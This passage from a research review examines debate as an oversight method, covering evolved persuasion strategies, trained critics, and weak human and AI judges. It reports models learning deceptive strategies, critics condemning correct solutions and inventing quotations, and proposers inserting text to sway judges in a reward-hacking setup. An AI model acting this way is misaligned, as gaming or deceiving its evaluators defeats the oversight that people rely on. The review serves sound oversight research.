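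If debate helps judges mainly by showing them both cases, a weak debater on the true side has an easier task than Irving and colleagues imagined. It needs to show the judge the decisive evidence, but it may not have to out-argue its opponent. However, the true side had failed to present that evidence in most of the debates that Khan's human judges got wrong.

The results are less reassuring in the last column of the table, which covers questions where the false side defended the answer that the model itself preferred. Judge accuracy in debate fell from 82.5% to 65.7% on those questions, and the truth advantage fell from about 270 Elo points to about 110. Some of the fall must come from the questions being harder, but a fall would also be expected if part of the truth advantage comes from believing the answer one defends. Debate's lead over double consultancy was also larger on these questions,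 at 3.7 points compared with 0.3, so replies may matter more when the model leans towards the wrong answer. Accuracy rose with training for both groups of questions.

### Strategies evolved for persuasion or for truth

A developer can also optimise a debater without changing its weights. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, from 2025, describes an experiment that evolved the debaters' instructions. Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters debated QuALITY questions before a judge from the same family. The experiment began with 35 short strategies in seven categories, including rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. After each tournament, the experimenters discarded the lower-rated half of each category and had a model write variations on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations. In one category, they kept the worst strategies instead, as a control.

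The tournaments used the Swiss system, as Khan's had. In each match, each strategy argued for each answer twice, once speaking first and once speaking second. The judge scored all four debates, and the strategy with the higher combined score won. In a second version of the experiment, strategies worked in pairs and earned points, adjusted for the question's difficulty, when the judge found the correct answer.

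The main result is that strategies selected for persuasion had a smaller *generalization gap* than strategies selected for truth in ten of the twelve combinations of model size and number of questions. The gap is the judge's accuracy on the questions used for selection minus its accuracy on new ones. The two gaps differed most, by 13.94 percentage points, for the smallest model with only three questions. In that case, the judge's accuracy was 11.67 points lower on new questions with truth-selected strategies and 2.27 points higher with persuasion-selected ones.

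The researchers conclude that competing to persuade produces reasoning that transfers better to new questions, but there is a simpler explanation. Selecting strategies by their accuracy on three questions favours those that happen to suit those questions. Selecting for persuasion never uses the correct answers, so it is less likely to inflate accuracy on the training questions. We should therefore expect a smaller gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new questions, even if the reasoning is no better. Accuracy on new questions is more informative than the gap, and by that measure the persuasive strategies often equalled or beat those selected for accuracy.

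In self-play, judges were also more accurate when debaters used more persuasive strategies, with a correlation of 0.89 in one run. Some of that correlation probably comes from including the deliberately bad strategies.

The ratings may also exaggerate how much the strategies improved. In a published example from the deception category, the original instruction "You try to manipulate" survived unchanged for at least 15 generations while the other strategies became long and elaborate. Its rating still rose from 485 to 628, which must reflect changes in the competition, since the instruction itself was the same. That put it within 17 points of the best strategy in its category, which would beat it only 52% of the time by the Elo formula.

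Original and evolved strategies therefore did compete against each other, each on the false side half of the time. As in Khan's tournament, the published results combine the true and false sides.

The experiment gives some reason to worry that longer optimisation could favour deception. In one run with the 7-billion-parameter model, rational argument was the strongest category until deception overtook it in the last two generations. The judge's instructions didn't mention checking quotations, which probably made deception easier. The researchers advise against optimising for persuasion alone because it can reward deceptive strategies.

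### A critic that learned to condemn correct solutions

In 2026, two teams trained debaters in a different format. One copy of a model, the proposer, solves a mathematics problem. Another copy, the critic, argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker model judges whether the final answer is correct. The critic is on the false side whenever the proposer is right.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with those of the other team, which trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition problems from the MATH dataset. The main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose during training. With this judge, it rose more than in training without a critic, but less than when the answer key provided the reward.

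Meanwhile, the critic learned to exploit the judge by condemning solutions in harsh, emphatic language whether or not it had found a mistake, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the debate format with the most turns, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps. When a copy of the debaters' own model judged instead, the same decline happened more slowly. These results come from one training run per set-up.

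The proposer kept improving even as the judge got worse. A correct solution was still more likely to win than an incorrect one, so the proposer still had a reason to find it. Training on debates can therefore produce better answers even as the debates become less useful for finding the truth. Although the two sides in these debates were copies of one model, the false side became much stronger. The critic also spoke last.

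The choice of problems may have contributed. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Qwen could already solve most of them, and the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to handicap it. When most solutions are correct, a critic mostly practices arguing the false side and has few real mistakes to point out.

### Limits on what the critic can write

The other team, at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether debate could prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. It trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on harder problems, similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own.

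The judge considered each debate eight times. If it accepted the solution in six of the eight, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The baseline, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), had no critic, and the judge saw only the solution.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* measures the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

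Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for incorrect solutions. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0. In an invented example, 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of these and 10 of the 30 incorrect ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.63. Suppose the proposer then learns to sound more convincing without getting better at mathematics, and the judge now accepts 68 correct and 25 incorrect solutions. The proposer's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.93, while the coefficient falls to 0.25.

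In the baseline, which had no critic, the proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text aimed at influencing the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
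|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the answer key. The two-point gain is small, and the reported 99.9% probability that debate was better is too high, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The team considers the stability more important, because without an answer key a developer couldn't tell when to stop training. But some of that stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer, so reward hacking might have appeared later anyway.

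Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, so it had not become more honest. Khan's team had struggled to stop debaters from conceding on the false side, but here the reward discouraged concessions without any explicit instruction. The trained critic pointed out real gaps in the reasoning. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, but these quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes.

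That outcome depended on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, including those about correct solutions. The team thinks debate training with current models will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The limit also has a drawback, since a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* likewise describes preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

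Exploiting a judge may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When the DeepMind team used only a fifth of the training problems, performance on new problems fell more for models rewarded by the answer key than for models rewarded by the judge. The team attributes this to the judge having the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Good generalization from persuasion training, which the strategy-evolution researchers took as a sign of better reasoning, could therefore also come from learning what a judge likes.

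### Rebuttals before a weaker judge

Arnesen's results suggested that rebuttals hardly matter, and the DeepMind team at first also found that letting the proposer answer the critic gave no advantage with the standard judge. The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems alone. The weakened judge was least reliable without a critic, better with one, and best when the proposer could also reply. Allowing the reply made the proposer nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no reply.

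The reason is probably that this judge couldn't recognise false criticism. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the critic mostly bluffed when the proposer couldn't reply, sometimes inventing quotations from the solution, and that the judge was easily swayed. A reply lets the true side point out the invention. The judge in Arnesen's debates could rely on checked quotations, so it needed replies less. However, the proposer also resorted to emphatic and accusatory language in its replies.

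Arcadia Alignment found that the effect also depends on the task. Its researchers selected among many candidate solutions, critiques and replies instead of training the model. Allowing a reply led to more correct solutions on programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles, but fewer on proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics.

These results make Arnesen's less reassuring for a weak debater on the true side. Presenting the right passage may be enough if the judge can check the evidence, but otherwise the true side also has to answer false attacks, which a weaker debater is likely to do less well.

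### Trained debaters against untrained ones

The DeepMind team ran some cross-play debates to see when each side stopped improving. It matched proposers and critics from different points in training, no more than 5% of the run apart. The proposer stopped making consistent progress about 40% of the way through training, and the critic after about 25%. The opponents were too similar to show what happens with a large debater gap, and the win rates don't separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

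A preliminary test came closer by training the proposer against a critic that did not learn. Whenever the proposer was wrong, a trained debater argued the false side against an untrained one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives no win rates for these debates and reports only that the results were similar to the baseline's or worse. The untrained critic apparently did little to protect the judge, and the team concluded that the two sides have to train together.

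In another experiment, the team reversed the roles and trained a critic against a fixed proposer. They rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, so it had to support correct solutions and refute incorrect ones, but it improved only slowly. The same model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well when the team rewarded it for that directly, so the critic's own judgement wasn't the obstacle. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge tended not to change its verdict. But when the team rewarded the critic for winning and let it write at any length, it soon learned to persuade the same judge that almost any solution was wrong.

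## A critic against the model that proposed the answer

The critics trained on mathematics problems were rewarded for attacking solutions, even correct ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* summarises a 2026 paper in which Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal let the critic choose whether to agree with the answer or object to it. The proposer and critic were again copies of one model, and the judge was a weaker one. After the critic responded, both debaters wrote rebuttals. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A program checked every answer, either by running the code on hidden tests or by comparing the grid with the target.

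When experimenters assign the sides, one debater always has the true answer. Here, the proposer tried to answer correctly but was wrong on 26% to 39% of the problems. When the critic agreed with it, nobody argued for a false answer if the proposer was right, and nobody argued for the true answer if it was wrong. The open debates that Kenton and colleagues analysed also started from the model's own choice but always included an opponent.

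Kenton and colleagues assigned the consultant's answer at random and found that debate beat consultancy on every task. Elasky's team changed this comparison too, letting the consultant defend its own answer, which makes consultancy harder for debate to beat. Fabien Roger had argued for this arrangement in a 2024 post, *Open consultancy*. He thought letting a possibly deceptive model choose its answer could work if developers trained it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible.

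One reader of the team's post, apparently Julian Michael, objected that the format sounded like a "scaffolded grader" and that oversight research needs to test adversarial debate. Replying in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and his co-authors agreed that their debates aren't adversarial and said they plan to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial debates.

### A measure for judges that tend to agree

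Most of the proposers' answers were correct, so a judge could score well by accepting everything. The team therefore used macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + f + m}$$

where *h* is the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, *f* the number of times it gave it wrongly, and *m* the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. A perfect judge scores 1.

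Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts all of them is 70% accurate. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.41. Another judge accepts 55 of the correct answers and 15 of the 30 incorrect ones. It is also 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.64 because it rejects half of the incorrect answers.

### Gains for three of five pairings

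The table gives macro-F1 for each pairing of debaters and judge, along with the share of problems that each model solved on its own.

| Debaters | Judge | Problems | Debater alone | Judge alone | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | 0.766 | 0.906 |
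| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in the first three rows, which contain the most capable models. All three gains were statistically significant, though the two on logic are imprecise because there were only about 120 puzzles. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance.

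In one programming problem, a critic helped the judge catch a faulty program. The task was to construct a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs, found no fault and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, tried three nodes with a total of 3, found that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program.

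Extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. In one test, a second consultant solved the same programming problems and defended its own answer without seeing the first one's work. This made no significant difference with the larger Qwen models and lowered macro-F1 by about six points with the smaller ones.

However, part of the gain for the larger Qwen models came from the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defence and write its own test. With simpler instructions, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 for consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 for debate, which roughly halved debate's gain over consultancy. The original instructions had apparently led the judge to reject too many correct programs when there was no critic to support them.

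The results are still much better than those of an earlier study by Elasky and Nakasako, in which debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Elasky and Nakasako later attributed some of this to BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks on which debate had greatly increased the judge's apparent acceptance of wrong answers. They reviewed its 1,140 tasks and found problems in 57%, such as ambiguous instructions or tests that rejected valid programs. In one task, both debaters followed the instructions and wrote programs that returned ten dates, and the judge accepted them, but the test required nine.

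### A critic that classifies better than the judge

Models are often better at checking answers than at producing them, and this was true of the stronger model in all five pairings. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but correctly classified 76% to 91% of the proposed answers. Two of the pairings still gained nothing from debate, so this advantage can't be enough to make debate help.

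The team concluded that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The next table has figures for both conditions. The critic's macro-F1 is calculated from the published rates at which it rightly and wrongly agreed or objected. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking, such as tracing the code or deriving the puzzle's rule.

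| Debaters and judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, answer only | Judge's macro-F1, debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
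| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three rows, the critic scored 12 to 20 points higher than a judge that saw only the answer, and debate raised the judge's score roughly to the critic's level. The gpt-oss critic scored lower than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic scored barely higher, so neither could help its judge much.

Both conditions fail in the last two rows, so comparing the pairings can't separate their effects. The team came closer to isolating the first condition by giving the larger Qwen models' transcripts to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B itself. This judge needed less help, since its macro-F1 was already 0.80 when it saw only the answer. The critic's lead shrank from about 20 points to five, and the gain from debate over consultancy fell from 14 points to three.

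### Checking or deferring

One transcript shows what can happen when only the second condition fails. A gpt-oss proposer wrote a program that worked for every input except zero, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic correctly said that the program failed at zero, though it got the printed value wrong. The judge then drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program didn't have. It accepted the program with 99% confidence, so the true side lost.

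The evidence that judges in the successful pairings check the critic is weaker. Claude Opus assessed the judges' reasoning with a questionnaire, and no human had verified its assessments. A judge can also write out a check and still follow the critic. In the June update of their post, the team reported that for the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases in a class that it identifies) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which could explain some of the drop, but the team now thinks the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time.

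If so, the first condition matters most, because a judge that simply copies another classifier will improve only if that classifier is better than the judge. This would be a fragile basis for oversight, since the judge would have little protection against a mistaken or deceptive critic.

The critics in this study objected to only about 1% to 3% of the correct logic answers and 4% to 16% of the correct programs. False objections to code were more common, probably because a critic can write a plausible but wrong account of what a program does. In one case, the critic skipped a line that updates a counter while tracing a program, concluded that the program failed, and repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. These critics were not trained to win, unlike the mathematics critics that learned to condemn correct solutions.

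### Removing the rebuttals

The team also tested a version in which the judge saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening statement. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to macro-F1 in the three pairings where debate helped, and 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same.

Rebuttals did change the verdicts of the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B. Out of 988 problems, they turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections. The judge's error rate hardly changed, so the proposer's replies mostly made it accept more answers, whether or not they were correct.

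The critic read the answer before its opening statement, so even the short version included one direct response. The experiments also don't show what rebuttals would contribute if the models trained on the verdicts.

### Mathematics and the dispute over macro-F1

The June update added three pairings on olympiad-level mathematics, where a pairing is a pair of models on one type of problem. It reported that debate helped in "five of eight pairings" and had no effect on "the other two", which omits one. The figures show gains in five and no significant gain in three. The study still has only five pairs of models, because the three pairs that had worked on code also did the mathematics.

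| Debaters and judge, mathematics | Macro-F1, answer only | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain in balanced accuracy, debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 6.3 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 2.3 points (not significant) |

In all three pairings, the judge did worse after hearing a consultant than when it saw the answer alone. With gpt-oss, the judge did only as well after a debate as it did with the answer alone. Only the larger Qwen models' debates helped the judge do better than it did with the answer alone.

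The team had earlier considered this kind of mathematics a poor test of debate. In pilot debates, models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, even on recently released problems. A critic could expose a real flaw in the reasoning even though the answer was correct. The first version of the post proposed grading the steps instead, but the June results still depend on the final answer.

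The reader who questioned the format also objected to macro-F1, which rewards a judge for giving both verdicts at similar rates. Suppose half of the answers are correct and two judges guess at random. The one that accepts half of the answers scores 0.50, and the one that accepts 90% scores 0.40. Since consultancy makes judges accept more answers, debate could appear better merely because it makes them accept fewer, even if they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

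The team accepted the point and calculated how much it mattered for the larger Qwen models on code. A judge that guessed at random, but accepted answers as often as the real judge did, would score 0.498 with debate and 0.487 with consultancy. That is a difference of one point, and the observed difference was 14. The team also reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of incorrect answers rejected. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure, however often the judge accepts. Debate raised balanced accuracy by 13 to 14 points in the three original successes.

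The objection has more force for mathematics. With the larger Qwen models, debate did improve results, but the gain looks much bigger in macro-F1 (15.5 points) than in balanced accuracy (6.3) or plain accuracy (2.5).

### When the stronger model is wrong

When a judge oversees a stronger model, the most important cases are those where the proposer is wrong. The table roughly estimates how often the judge accepted these wrong answers, based on the paper's error rates. For Gemini, the published figures for the answer alone don't quite agree, so the table gives a range.

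| Debaters and judge | Proposer wrong | Critic endorses the wrong answer | Judge accepts it, answer only | Judge accepts it, consultancy | Judge accepts it, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 39% | 51% | 40% | 70% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 38% | 22% | 35–45% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 26% | 27% | 64% | 61% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 32% | 53% | 40% | 42% | 42% |
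| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 35% | 37% | 32% | 38% | 43% |

In the first three rows, the judge accepted wrong answers substantially less often with a critic than in consultancy, but still accepted between about a fifth and a half of them. In the last two rows, the critic did not reduce how often the judge accepted wrong answers.

Debate made Opus 4.5 better at catching wrong answers than a consultant did, but slightly worse than it was with no arguments at all. It accepted 47% of the wrong answers after a debate, 70% after hearing a consultant, and 40% when it saw the answer alone. But when it saw the answer alone, it rejected answers too readily, including about a third of the correct ones, whereas after a debate it rejected almost no correct answers.

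The Opus critic endorsed about half of the wrong answers, usually after adopting the proposer's interpretation of the puzzle and checking the answer against it. A copy of the proposer is likely to find the same misinterpretation plausible. Another reader suggested using critics from a different model family for this reason, and the team agreed that shared blind spots were likely.

The critic and the proposer in the study were always copies of the same model, so the results don't show whether a weak critic can stop a strong proposer that is wrong.

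Arcadia Alignment separately varied the number of attempts given to the proposer and the critic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued both sides, so they didn't differ in underlying ability, and Qwen3.6-35B was the judge. On programming problems without a critic, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. A single unselected critique removed this effect, even though the proposer had more attempts than the critic. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy on these problems, logic puzzles or formal proofs. But there were only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from a stronger critic.

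The first condition from Elasky's team compares the critic with the judge, which suggests that a critic weaker than the proposer could still help if it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did. The benefit should disappear as the critic's ability to do this falls towards the judge's. This prediction assumes that the proposer is honestly mistaken, as it was in these experiments, and not choosing errors that the critic is likely to miss.

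## Strong debaters before weaker judges

The judge gap partly determines whether a critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does. If models keep improving faster than the people and models that check them, this gap will widen, and judges may make more mistakes.

An experimenter can widen the gap between debaters and judge by choosing a weaker judge or by making both debaters stronger, but these changes may have different effects. A weaker judge follows less of the argument, while stronger debaters argue better for the truth as well as for the false side. In all but one of the experiments below, both debaters were copies of the same model, so those experiments don't directly test a strong debater against a weak one.

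### One pair of debaters, many judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues released *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which kept the debaters the same and varied the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and quantum computers. Each debater wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. The judges were eight language models and 507 people without expertise in these topics.

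Each judge chose between the true and the false statement before and after reading the debate, which showed how many judges the debate corrected and how many it misled. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. The debater on the false side also had to claim that nobody had ever developed reliable supersonic aircraft. In the first round, while its opponent cited Concorde, it argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Having to defend such a sweeping falsehood probably made the false side easier to beat.

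Only 92 of the 507 people took part in the version that produced the main result. The others questioned a consultant, answered a different question after the debate, or discussed the debate in groups. The table compares the 92 with the five proprietary models. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
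|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

The gains for people (p = .028) and GPT-5.2 (p = .044) were statistically significant at the usual .05 level, but Claude Sonnet 4's six-point loss was not (p = .068).

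The debates moved people towards the truth. Of the 23 who changed their answer, 19 changed to the correct one. If people had switched at random, 13 or 14 of the 23 would have switched to the correct answer, because slightly more than half of the participants started out wrong. But the false side still won 42% of the debates, and with so few participants, a final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Consultancy didn't help. Among the 80 people who heard a single consultant, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

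All three small open models were less accurate than when they answered by themselves. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5 7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance. Only Gemma's decline was statistically significant.

Much of this decline came from the order of the arguments. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. These differences are equivalent to about 330 and 300 Elo points, roughly the widest gap between debaters in the 2024 tournament. Argument order can therefore lead a sufficiently weak judge to strongly favor one of two evenly matched debaters.

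### How much the starting point explains

Debate made people more accurate and Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate, but this contrast is hard to interpret because the judges started at very different levels. The models had probably learned most of these facts in training, and a judge that starts at 85% has more room to get worse than to improve.

Suppose a judge's accuracy before a debate is *a*. The debate corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and makes it lose a share *l* of its right ones. Its accuracy afterwards is

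$$a' = a(1-l) + (1-a)c$$

The debate raises accuracy only if *a* is lower than *c*/(*c* + *l*). For the people in the table, this break-even point is 77%. If they had started at 85.3%, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, and still changed their answers at the same rates, they would have fallen to about 81%. If Claude Sonnet 4 had started at the people's 41.3%, it would have risen to about 47%. The debate therefore helped the people and hurt Claude Sonnet 4 largely because they started at different accuracies.

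By this measure, people used debates better than Claude Sonnet 4, whose break-even point is 63%, but not better than the other models. The break-even points are 82% for GPT-4o, 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97% for GPT-5.2, while Gemini 3 Flash lost no right answers. These figures are rough, since some are based on fewer than 20 wrong answers. The rates would probably also have been different if the models had started with lower accuracy. A model that gets only 15% of the questions wrong may be wrong mostly on hard ones, whereas many of the people were close to guessing.

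However, the starting point does not fully explain how far the small open models fell. Gemma must have lost at least 34% of its right answers, Llama at least 16% and Qwen at least 14%, compared with 11% for people.

Carro and colleagues tried to even out the starting points by instructing each model to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. This brought the proprietary models' average accuracy before the debate close to 50%. After the debate, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, while the other three models hardly changed.

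An average near 50% doesn't make these models comparable to people, however. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it was assigned a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it was assigned a false one, so its answers moved slightly further towards the assigned belief. GPT-5.2's answers also moved that way, and its accuracy with a false belief fell from 17% to 6%. Among people who started with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. The models were instructed to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps the false answer may be giving more weight to the first half of that instruction, which is different from a person failing to recognise a good argument.

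The paper also suggests that debate may work best when the gap in capability between the debaters and the judge is neither very small nor very large. This would mean that Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters to benefit and the small open models were too weak. The results fit this explanation poorly, because GPT-5.2, a stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4, should have benefited even less, and people, who knew little about the topics, did benefit. Carro and colleagues call the interpretation tentative, since people and models differ in more than capability.

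The questions are another source of uncertainty, because no outside expert checked the statements and some are open to dispute. A well-informed judge might reject the "true" general position on bioprinting, for instance, which is that 3D printing has already made it possible to fabricate human organs.

### Several weak judges instead of one

A panel of weak judges might be more reliable than a single one. Carro and colleagues grouped the answers of people who had read the same debate into threes and took the majority answer in each group. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or to 65.3% when confident members' answers were given more weight. In the experiments that supplied these votes, individuals were 54% to 63% accurate after the debate, so voting helped somewhat, but most of the improvement came from the debate. When people discussed the debate before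 answering again, they became more confident but no more accurate.

Panels of models gained less. Majority voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly improve accuracy, and seven copies did no better than three. Requiring the copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Panels that mixed models and personas did better, with discussion raising the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because these panels varied model and persona together, either could explain the better results.

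In the panels of identical models, judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority. With three judges, those who held the correct answer abandoned it somewhat more often (25.8%) than those who held a false one switched to the correct answer (17.7%). The paper suggests that this could challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the difference wasn't statistically significant in the three-judge panels, and the judges were following instructions about what to believe. The result is better evidence that several copies of one weak judge share its faults.

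### Beliefs that people bring with them

Few people hold firm views on the topics in the 2026 experiment. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject where many people do, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. Half of the 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. Two copies of GPT-4o, with access to reference sources, argued over three rounds, and the judges could question them during the debate.

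Across 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. The two groups gained almost equally. Judges with mainstream beliefs went from 64.2% to 71.1%, and sceptics from 62.0% to 69.0%. The improvements reported in the abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are debate's lead over consultancy, though they can give the impression that debate helped one group much more. The lead was much larger for mainstream judges because they became less accurate after hearing a consultant, while sceptics became more accurate. For sceptics, the lead was not statistically significant. Each person judged several claims, so the sessions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

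General beliefs mattered less than how sure a judge was about the particular claim. Debate corrected mistaken judges 62% of the time when they rated their confidence below 40 out of 100, but only 33% of the time when they rated it above 70. A confident judge is therefore more likely to stay wrong, even when the true side has an equal opponent and good sources. Carro and colleagues found that less confident human judges also gained somewhat more, but the difference wasn't significant.

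The consultancy sessions give an idea of what happens when no one argues for the true answer. In Rahman and colleagues' results, with all groups combined, judges were right in 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for the true answer and 37% of those where the consultant argued for a false one. Among judges who started with the correct answer, 60% of mainstream judges abandoned it after hearing a consultant argue for a false answer, compared with 39% of sceptics, perhaps because the sceptics also distrusted the consultant more.

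Accuracy with debate is 70%, between these two extremes. It should drop towards 37% as the true side gets weaker, but neither this study nor the one from 2026 tested how quickly.

In a second experiment with models as judges, those told to imitate people of particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 69.8% for those without such instructions. Models with assigned beliefs did much worse in the 2026 experiment, and Carro and colleagues suggest that their own instructions may have overridden the models' knowledge more strongly. A result that depends this much on the wording of the instructions is weak evidence about the effect of the judge gap.

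### Letting the debaters settle it themselves

A weak judge might also do better if the debaters first tried to agree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models answer difficult exam questions independently and kept only the questions that exactly one model got right. In the debate condition, each model defended its answer for five turns. In *disagreement resolution*, the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A judge then read the discussion and answered the question.

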